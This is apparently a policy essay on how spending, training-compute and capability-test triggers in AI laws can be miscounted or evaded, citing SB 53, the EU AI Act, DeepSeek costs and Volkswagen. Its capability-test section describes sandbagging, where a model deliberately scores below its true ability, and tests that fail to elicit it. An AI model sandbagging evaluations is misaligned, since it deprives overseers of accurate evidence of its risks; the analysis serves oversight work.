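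The evidence is less informative about a company that keeps its research in one place but relabels some of it. The example company could describe $60 million of its research as product engineering and report $990 million instead of $1.05 billion. It could also ask a cloud supplier to charge $60 million less for computing and accept new shares worth $60 million in return. Its research would be the same in either case. To avoid a profit trigger, a developer would instead overpay the supplier.

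### California's $100 million test

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost test after critics warned that cheaper computing would eventually bring ordinary models above the operations threshold. Developers would have had to value the computing at average cloud prices when training began, so a discount from a friendly supplier would not have lowered the reported cost.

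The cost test would also have stopped covering equally capable models as computing prices fell. The example company's $250 million training run would have cost less than $100 million once those prices had fallen by more than 60%. That is reasonable if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models at any given time, but not if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

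Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought focusing on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Later laws and bills moved away from the cost of a single model. New York dropped its model-cost test, and the July FRONTIER text uses total spending over three years, which also makes it less useful to delay a payment by a few weeks.

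### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which matched leading American models on many tests, for $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Of this total, $5.328 million was for initial training, $238,000 for training the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000 for post-training, which teaches a model to give useful answers.

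DeepSeek stated that its reported training cost left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips. It is plausible as the cost of computing for the training run alone. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's size and training data that the run would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, but it put the cost at only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed a lower hourly price for computing. A developer that could choose the hourly price could therefore greatly lower its reported cost without changing the run.

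Casper and colleagues call DeepSeek's figure an example of "myopic" accounting. They point out that V3 learned from the outputs of a stronger teacher model, R1, whose cost DeepSeek had left out of V3's total and not reported elsewhere. They conclude that V3 cost much more than $6 million.

DeepSeek's papers support only part of this account. V3 did learn from examples that "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" had written, and in a test on an older DeepSeek model, such examples raised a math score from 74.6% to 83.2%. But the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025 cannot have written V3's examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built this R1 on V3's base model and used the finished V3 to write and judge some of its training examples. An earlier version of R1 must have written V3's examples, and the cost tables in the V3 and R1 papers don't list it.

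DeepSeek has since put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. This figure is also incomplete, since it excludes the base model, which cost about $5.6 million, and preparatory experiments on a smaller model. If the earlier version of R1 used as V3's teacher cost about as much to train and needed no separate base model, including it would raise V3's total by only 5%. The research and experiments that DeepSeek left out might still make the true cost much greater.

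### What to count toward a model's cost

Casper and colleagues propose that developers count all the technical costs of a project, including preparing data, training a teacher model and runs they later abandon. Suppose a law applies to any model that costs more than $100 million, and the example company trains a smaller student model on its main model's outputs. Under the proposal, the cost of training the main model would count toward the student's cost.

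| | Amount, $ million | Final run only | Casper and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's final training run | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Teacher's final training run | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Abandoned runs | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Preparing data | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Safety testing | 10 | 0 | Exempt |
| Researchers' pay | 120 | 0 | Not counted |
| **Cost of the model** | | **40** | **345** |

The company could still argue that only part of the teacher model's cost should count toward this student. If it trained five students and divided the teacher's cost equally among them, this student's total would fall to $145 million. Casper and colleagues suggest that legislatures might regulate developers or families of similar models instead, but leave the details open. A yearly total for the whole company avoids the problem because it counts each dollar once, regardless of which model the money was spent on.

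One definition of development excludes human labor, operations and hardware purchases. Read literally, it would let a company lower its counted development cost by having its own employees write training examples instead of buying them from a contractor.

Casper and colleagues would also exempt models and data that others give away, because anyone can use them and their cost is often impossible to trace. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Under this exemption, V3's cost would not include any of OpenAI's spending.

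A developer could abuse the exemption by publishing its own half-finished model and then treating it as free. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a look-back period, so that a developer must still count anything it released itself in the six months or so before it began developing the new model. If the example company published its main model and waited seven months before starting on the student, the student's cost would fall to $95 million. Escaping the rule this way would be expensive for the company, because it sells access to the model it would be giving away. A developer that publishes its models anyway, as DeepSeek does, would only have to wait for the look-back period to pass before starting the next one.

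The last exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data or testing whether a model threatens national security. Without this exemption, a developer whose costs were heading for $102 million might cancel $5 million of safety tests to stay below the threshold. But the exemption also gives a developer at $108 million a reason to describe $10 million of ordinary training as safety work. Safety work and ordinary training are hard to separate, because the same human feedback can teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to give better answers.

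Casper and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call "safetywashing". They would require developers to justify every estimate and exemption in an itemized report that an auditor can check. An auditor could easily recognize the removal of abuse images, but would need considerable expertise to judge whether a round of training had also made the model more capable. Legislators could avoid the relabeling by counting safety work toward a slightly higher threshold, but some developers near that threshold would still be tempted to cancel tests.

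### How much spending do companies relabel?

The best evidence on relabeling comes from a Chinese tax program. From 2008, companies that spent a large enough share of sales on research could pay 15% tax on profits instead of 25%. For the largest companies, the required share was 3%, so a company with sales of 1 billion yuan needed to report 30 million yuan of research spending. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011 and found that many reported just enough research spending to qualify.

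Because Chinese accounts record research as an administrative expense, Chen and colleagues could check whether other administrative expenses, such as office salaries and travel, fell when companies reached the research threshold. Among large companies, these other expenses fell by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending required. Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of companies' choices to these records and estimated that 24.2% of the research spending reported by participating companies was not for research.

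That percentage is a share of all reported research, not of the increase that the program caused. An earlier article with the same title, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), attributed 45% of the increase in 2009 to relabeling. The 2021 estimates imply a higher share, roughly 70%, though this calculation combines an average with a median. A company that reported exactly 3% would have actually spent about 2.3% on research. If it had increased its real research by 16.4%, as the median participant did, it would have started at about 2%, so relabeling would explain about 0.7 points of the 1-point rise.

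Some of the drop in other expenses may have been genuine, for instance if companies began to record research they had previously overlooked. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their other results barely changed. Companies relabeled expenses even though they had to apply for the tax cut and pass a special audit. There was no sign that they had manipulated their sales figures, which the tax authority could check against customers' invoices.

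Unlike these companies, which wanted to report more research, an AI developer near a spending trigger would want to report less. It might record researchers as customer support staff, or charge the chips used for experiments to the service it sells. We can't predict from the Chinese percentages how often this would happen, but it might be harder to catch. An auditor in China could examine each expense that a company called research, while an AI regulator would have to look through everything that a developer had called something else. The itemized report should therefore also list the spending that the developer did not count as research.

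A laboratory that does little besides build models would have few other spending categories to use for relabeling, while a company like Google would have many. But a regulator would have only a handful of developers to audit. Chen and colleagues found that when relabeling is common, a notch can encourage real research more cheaply than a general tax credit, partly because the government can concentrate its audits on fewer companies.

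### Would research tax credits discourage underreporting?

Many countries reward companies for reporting more research spending, which could offset the incentive to report less. Chen and colleagues describe the basic US research tax credit as 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount. The credit is worth about 16 cents per extra dollar of qualifying spending, rather than 20, at the 21% federal tax rate, because claiming it reduces the company's other deductions.

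If the example company lowered its reported research spending from $1.05 billion to $1 billion, it would lose about $8 million in credits, almost as much as the $10 million a year that a large developer's duties cost in the earlier example. But a company that spent $1.01 billion would lose only $1.6 million by reporting $1 billion. At these rates, any developer less than about $63 million above the threshold would gain by underreporting.

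Even this deterrent would work only if the same figure determined both the credit and the safety duties, and tax law and an AI law would probably define research differently. The example company could claim the credit on all $1.05 billion and tell the AI regulator that $60 million of it had gone to specialized systems that the AI law did not cover. An unprofitable developer also can't use the credit immediately, although it can save the credit for later years.

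Legislators could require developers to give the regulator the research figures from their tax returns and explain any difference from the figures they report to the regulator. A developer could still have a good explanation, but it could no longer give the regulator and the tax authority different figures without either of them noticing.

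## Training compute

Training compute is appealing as a trigger in large part because it measures how many arithmetic operations went into a model. A friendly supplier can cut a developer's computing bill, and an accountant can record researchers as support staff, but neither changes that number.

The count still depends on which operations the developer includes. The example company used 9×10^25 operations to train its main model and 4×10^25 to generate training text for it, for a total of 1.3×10^26. California's threshold is 10^26, so the company has crossed it only if both amounts count.

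### Two ways to count operations

A developer can calculate the total from the model's design. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

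operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The example company's model has 500 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^13), or 9×10^25. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so counting all of them would overstate the compute.

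Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter per token used for prediction. Suppose an earlier model of the same size, 500 billion parameters, wrote 40 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best of them as training data. Generating all 40 trillion took 2 × (5×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 4×10^25 operations.

The other method starts from the hardware:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

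Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and utilization is the share of their peak speed that they achieve in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9×10^20 in a week at full speed. Suppose the example company used 30,000 newer chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, for 87 days, or about 62.5 million chip-hours. The chips would perform 9×10^25 operations at 40% utilization, which matches the result of the first method, and slightly more than 10^26 at 45%.

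An inspector who knew only the chip-hours could therefore put the training run on either side of California's threshold by changing one assumption. Many chips also run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format would put the estimate off by about a factor of two. Heim and Koessler noted that no standard method existed for counting compute. The details matter a good deal to a developer that is 10% below a threshold, although Heim and Koessler thought they mattered little because the compute in the largest training runs was growing fourfold every year.

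### What the laws count

The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. An explanatory passage, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and synthetic data is material that another model produced. California's SB 53 counts the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but does not mention synthetic data.

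The example company could therefore argue that its California total is 9×10^25. If that is correct, the company has never trained a frontier model and has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. The state could answer that the text was part of what the model "was trained using", and that the statute lists what the count must include but doesn't exclude anything else. No court has settled the question. The argument wouldn't help the company in Europe, where both totals are far above the 10^25 threshold.

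| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate teacher model | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Training a model that grades answers during reinforcement learning | Not named, but arguably covered | Not named, but arguably covered |
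| Enlarging an existing model | Probably counts | Counts as a material modification |
| Another company's later changes | That company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Covers that company only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself |
| Running the finished model for users | Does not count | Does not count |

The one-third rule comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. Suppose a company further trains someone else's model, which originally took 3×10^25 operations to train. If the company adds 9×10^24 operations, or 30%, the original developer remains the only provider. If the company adds 1.2×10^25, or 40%, it becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure compares its own operations with a third of the legal threshold. The rule spares the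 many businesses that make small adjustments to a model, but it also lets a company avoid all of the provider's duties by stopping at 33%.

The 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, is narrower than the EU's. It mainly covers the operations that train the final model and leaves out much of the work around it. Heim and Koessler recommended that guidance and said regulators should count only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that downstream developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring it. Under either approach, the example company would probably report about 9×10^25 operations.

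A developer could also have someone else generate the data. If the example company bought the 40 trillion tokens from a supplier, its own records would not include the computation used to generate them, and it might not know how many operations the supplier had used. Or it could train on answers that its models had already written for paying customers, if the customers' terms allowed it. It could then argue that the operations used to generate those answers were never part of training, because it had performed them to earn revenue.

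California's definition handles unfinished runs better. It covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, so the law already applies to a company partway through a planned 1.3×10^26 run. But a company whose written plan stops at 9.9×10^25 is outside the definition until it decides to continue.

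### Does less compute mean less danger?

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were hard to circumvent because a developer that trained a model with less compute would generally get a weaker, less risky one. They limited this claim to a given model design and training method. They knew that methods improve over time but regarded this as gradual progress rather than an attempt to evade the rule. They also wanted thresholds to be only a first filter, with tests of each model helping to determine its safeguards.

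Within those limits the argument is sound, but a developer close to a threshold gives up very little at first by staying below it. The 23% cut that would bring the example company down to 10^26 equals about two months of growth when compute grows fourfold a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers expect companies to stop just below the threshold for this reason. Staying there is much harder, because after two years rivals that kept growing would be using 16 times as much compute, and a company that relied on the same methods would fall far behind.

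A company can change its methods to make a model more capable without a matching increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even at the low end, a model trained with 3×10^25 operations could perform as well as one trained with 1.5×10^26 operations that lacked those improvements.

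*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), examines four techniques that use less training compute without reducing capability: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, enlarging one, and using more compute when the model answers. The paper responds to the EU Act and to a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Its estimates of the savings are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

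The executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer might have trained a model with just under 10^26 operations and then fine-tuned it heavily. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improved performance by about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original compute, and proposed counting it when it exceeds 15% of that compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it counts all the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning.

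Some training operations improve a model more than others, but a compute total counts them all equally. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. However, OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more compute on each answer. Reinforcement learning raised the Chinese model R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

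A developer near a threshold could therefore cut its pre-training and use some of the saved compute for reasoning training, which would lower its total and might improve its model. The same results are a problem for the EU's one-third rule, because a company could add reasoning ability to someone else's model with far less than a third of the original compute.

### Teachers and students

Distillation lets a developer leave out even more compute. Suppose the example company trains a student model with 50 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and runs its main model on each token so that the student can learn to imitate the output. The student's compute total depends on how far back the count goes.

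| Operations | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.5×10^24 | 4.5×10^24 |
| Running the main model as teacher | 1.5×10^25 | 2.0×10^25 |
| Training the main model | 9×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |
| Generating the main model's training text | 4×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 |

The compute in the first row alone leaves the student below both the European and Californian thresholds. Adding the teacher's output puts it above the European threshold, and adding the teacher's training puts it above California's as well. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the student's run. Casper and colleagues' cost-accounting principles would also include the teacher.

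Students vary in how much of their teacher's ability they keep. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student that retained 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, but that was a small model for a narrow range of language tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. Their estimate covers distillation, kickstarting (a teacher guides the early part of a student's training) and reincarnation (a new model starts from what an earlier one learned). They suggest that regulators account for this saving. Multiplying the student's own operations by ten would give 4.5×10^25, above Europe's threshold but below California's.

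The example company might also keep its main model private and sell only the student. In California the company would still have duties if the main model counts as a frontier model, because training one is enough. A large developer must also assess the risks from models that it uses internally. But if only the compute from the student's own training run counts, the student is not a frontier model, and the company could release it without the report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model. The law would then require fewer safeguards for the model that customers use than for the one kept inside the company. The result could be worse in Europe, where the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the market. Both models might escape those duties unless the Commission used its power to designate the student.

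Something close to this happened in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two models distilled from a larger, unreleased model called Behemoth. By the usual formula, the parameter and token counts that Meta published imply about 5×10^25 operations for Behemoth, 4×10^24 for Scout and 2×10^24 for Maverick. That puts Behemoth at about five times the EU's threshold and the two released models below it. This is not evidence that Meta was avoiding the threshold, because the EU's duties had not yet begun and companies ordinarily distill models, according to Epoch AI, because smaller ones are faster and need less computing to run. A company that did want to avoid the threshold could give the same explanation.

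New York's original act addressed this gap by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the example company's student would have cost about $6 million for its own training alone, so the rule would have covered it, but not a slightly smaller student.

### Enlarging a model and running it for longer

A developer can also add parameters to a trained model and continue training it instead of starting from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. A model that would take 1.3×10^26 operations from scratch might then take between 3.1×10^25 and 1.04×10^26. California's law adds the earlier model's training compute to that of the later training, so a developer cannot split one large run into two small ones and count them separately. But the law does not adjust for the compute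 saved, so the combined total can stay below the 10^26 threshold even when training from scratch would have exceeded it.

None of these laws counts inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference can make up for about 100 times less training. On some tasks, a model trained with 10^24 operations might therefore match one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

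Whoever runs the model pays for the extra compute with every answer. If an answer normally costs one cent, an answer with 1,000 times the compute costs $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot, but cheap for a criminal looking for one flaw in a bank's software. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the usual compute limits in its tests changed which tasks AI agents could complete.

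Tools can also make a model more capable without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's models use other software and makes them much better at programming. A developer cannot know during training how much compute or which tools users will add later, so lawmakers would struggle to include either in the definition of a frontier model. They could more easily require the developer to test the model with ample compute and tools.

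### When efficiency defeats the threshold

Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

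Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates models' compute from public information, replied to backslashN that the strongest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more compute. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer in California, but most of its 2026 releases would not legally be frontier models, so SB 53 would not require a report with each of them. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway.

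There is no sign that Anthropic trained these models to stay below the threshold. Any developer would like to produce the same model with less compute, whether or not a law sets a threshold. A trigger can therefore stop working even if every company reports honestly and none tries to avoid it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two. The largest developers would probably still cross the threshold, because they keep increasing their compute. But models below it would increasingly have the abilities that had worried legislators a year or two earlier, and the law would not cover them.

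Heim and Koessler foresaw this and recommended updating the thresholds, though they noted reasons to raise them as well as lower them. For example, a better understanding of the models might show that those just above a threshold pose little risk. An early draft of SB 1047 tried to adjust its threshold automatically. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators dropped this wording. It would have kept up with progress, but developers would have had to predict a new model's performance before training it, and could have argued over which tests to use.

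### 10^25 or 10^26?

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this would burden smaller companies.

The figures partly support Sacks. With the chips in the earlier example, at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, compared with $139 million for 10^26. Many startups can raise $14 million. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI concluded that regulators will have to either raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with a large number of models.

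Anthropic's disclosure strengthened the case for the lower threshold, because a rule that leaves out most of the year's Claude models misses much of what it was meant to cover. A threshold of 10^25 is also harder for a frontier developer to avoid. The example company would have to cut its compute by 92% instead of 23%, and would exceed the threshold whether or not its generated text counted. However, the same disputes over counting would then arise at smaller developers, which have fewer lawyers to handle them.

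Lowering the threshold would solve the problem only temporarily. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers will need only 10^25 operations after about 15 months to match a model that takes 10^26 today.

Anthropic has commercial reasons both to oppose and to support a threshold of 10^25. The law would cover far more of its own models, but it would also impose costs that Anthropic can afford more easily than smaller rivals can. Sacks's objection is strongest if crossing the threshold brings audits and continuing assessments. It is much weaker if a small developer only has to notify the government and report serious incidents, while companies with more money or more dangerous models have heavier duties. Heim and Koessler's first filter would work roughly this way.

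A legislature could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But the regulator would have to know the size of that run, and one company could free its competitors from the rule by training an enormous model. The legislature could also rely less on thresholds. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet.

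### What chips, bills and power use reveal

Outsiders can use a company's chip records to set an upper limit on its training compute. A company with 3,000 of the example chips could not perform 10^26 operations in a year, even if every chip ran at full speed without a break. An inspector who trusted the list of chips could clear that company without learning anything about its models.

The same records are much less useful for a company with many chips. The example company's 30,000 chips could perform about 3.8×10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilization. The company might have used a quarter of that to train its main model and the rest to serve customers, or it might have trained a much larger model.

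Cloud bills also show the dates and the type of chip. For the 87-day run, a bill would show 62.5 million chip-hours and, at $2 each, a charge of $125 million. Heim and Koessler suggest that computing suppliers could confirm such usage without revealing the developer's technical secrets. A supplier can see that thousands of chips worked together for three months, which usually means training. It would have more trouble telling whether a model generating text all day was answering customers or producing training data, and the example company's position in California depends on that distinction.

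Electricity use is harder still to interpret. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run would use 42 megawatts, enough for an outsider to notice. But the chips would use about as much power if they were serving customers. Developers can also make a training run harder to recognize from outside by spreading it across several sites.

Company-wide spending is the least informative measure of any one model's compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices and speeds assumed here, that would buy about 7×10^27 operations, or 70 times California's threshold. Nesov had guessed from prices and chip data that the Claude Opus 4 models each took about 3×10^26 operations in their initial training.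 After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov cut the estimate of the number of chips involved from about 50,000 to 25,000.

A reliable count therefore requires the developer's own logs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record the chip-hours, chip type, purpose and model for every computing job. Dean and Larsen want to limit the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, but an auditor could use the same log to add up the hours behind a single model. They concede that companies could defeat a basic version of the system, and estimate that extra safeguards would keep the error to about 6%.

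An error of that size would not matter for the example company, because its main run would still be below 10^26 operations and its full total would still be above that. The auditor would have to decide whether the 4×10^25 operations that generated text counted toward the model's training compute. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses a similar problem and recommends counting doubtful cases, because missing work that makes AI more capable is worse than including some that does not. A company that wanted to exclude a job would then have to show what the job was for.

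Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its internal risk teams have. An evaluator with that access could open a job recorded as customer service and check whether its output had ended up in a training set.

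## Capability tests

Under a capability threshold, extra duties begin once a model can perform some dangerous task well enough. The threshold is therefore based directly on what a model can do, which even an accurate count of operations does not show.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains several such thresholds. One covers any model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. For models at this level, Anthropic blocks dangerous requests with filters, limits who can bypass the filters, and guards the weights against theft.

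The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption is a proxy for a broader capability threshold, which covers any general-purpose model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act refers to "indicators and benchmarks" for judging this but names no test or passing score.

California's SB 53 leaves the thresholds to the companies. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

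Capability tracks the danger more closely than any other measure a trigger could use, but developers can lower a model's score without changing the model, because they usually run the tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the company tested the model mostly in-house.

A developer can get a misleadingly low score by not trying hard enough to bring out the model's full ability, or by choosing tests that make the model look safe. It can also word the threshold so that no test can settle whether the model has crossed it. The model might also score below its true ability on purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, whether the model or its developer causes it.

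### Bringing out a model's full ability

The effort to bring out everything a model can do in a test is called elicitation. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published guidance on how much of it a tester should do. METR's concern was that users, thieves or the developer's own staff might later improve a model with better prompts, tools or training, so a test of the model exactly as it stands could understate the risk. Its guidance sorts a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them:

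- **Spurious failures** come from bugs, refusals or bad habits, such as giving up with most of the time left. The tester should fix these and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept, for example. The tester should try to improve the model on practice tasks, but can count any failures that remain.
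- **Tradeoffs** are failures whose fix would cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of time, but one that never checks will make mistakes. The tester can either treat these as spurious or try to reduce them on practice tasks and accept what is left.

Suppose a law applies to any model that completes at least half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. The example company's main model completes 38, refuses nine, and fails six because the testing software crashes. The company could report 38%. If it fixed the refusals and crashes and ran those 15 tasks again, the model might complete ten, for a score of 48%. If it counted all 15 as successes, the score would be 53%. METR's guidance permits both of the last two methods, so the company could follow the guidance and still choose whether the law applied to its model.

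Refusals can affect scores far more than this. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known software flaws, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% with its safeguards off and 1.0% with them on. The lower figure describes what ordinary customers can do with the model, while the higher one is closer to what someone could do after stealing it. Anthropic published both, but a law that referred only to "the model's score" would let a developer report the lower one.

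Better prompts and tools had smaller effects in Anthropic's tests. In ExploitBench, models try to turn flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and earn up to 16 points for the skills they show. Extra prompts that told the model to keep working, or to finish before its budget ran out, raised Opus 4.8's score from 5.02 to 5.45, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 3.37 to 3.17. In another test, the models predicted which altered virus shells would assemble, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 unaided, 0.831 with a specialized protein model, and 0.783 when it could instead train a model on public data.

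Anthropic compared competent setups, so these results do not show how much a careless or reluctant tester would miss. The AI Security Institute's tests showed that computing limits can also affect results.

Even a developer that takes testing seriously can fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. That year it also dropped some numerical rules, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation, and promised instead to match the effort it expected from adversaries. The new standard is closer to the real risk, but it is much harder for an auditor to check than a percentage.

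### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently in tests. Starting with the 2009 model year, the company sold cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road.

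The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, asked West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. In 2014 the university's engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars met the limit in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models, it admitted installing software that lowered emissions during tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

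Regulators then made their tests harder to predict. The US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to encounter. The EU had already been preparing a road test that used portable equipment to measure emissions, and from September 2017 it required new car models to pass it. At first, the EU let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test.

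The comparison with AI fails because a developer's motive can be harder to prove than Volkswagen's. Volkswagen's software existed to recognize the emissions test, so the company had no innocent explanation once investigators found it. A developer that ends a capability test early may be hiding something, but it may also be saving money, hurrying to meet a release date or unaware of a better method, and its records could look the same in every case.

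Outsiders could also find the truth about Volkswagen simply by driving the cars. But an outsider who tried the CyberGym tasks on the public version of Opus 4.8 would have scored about 1%, because that version has its safeguards on. For this model, the company's own test revealed far more danger than an outsider's test would have.

METR's guidance lists some warning signs for auditors, such as a model failing many easy tasks, or its score falling after the tester discards and repeats some attempts. But METR described its advice as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

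### Choosing the tests

Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk on Opus 4.8, instead of its full set. It reasoned that the model was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which had already been through expert testing and trials with human participants. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests.

In one test, the models had to design DNA fragments that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believed its grading script had wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and said it does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

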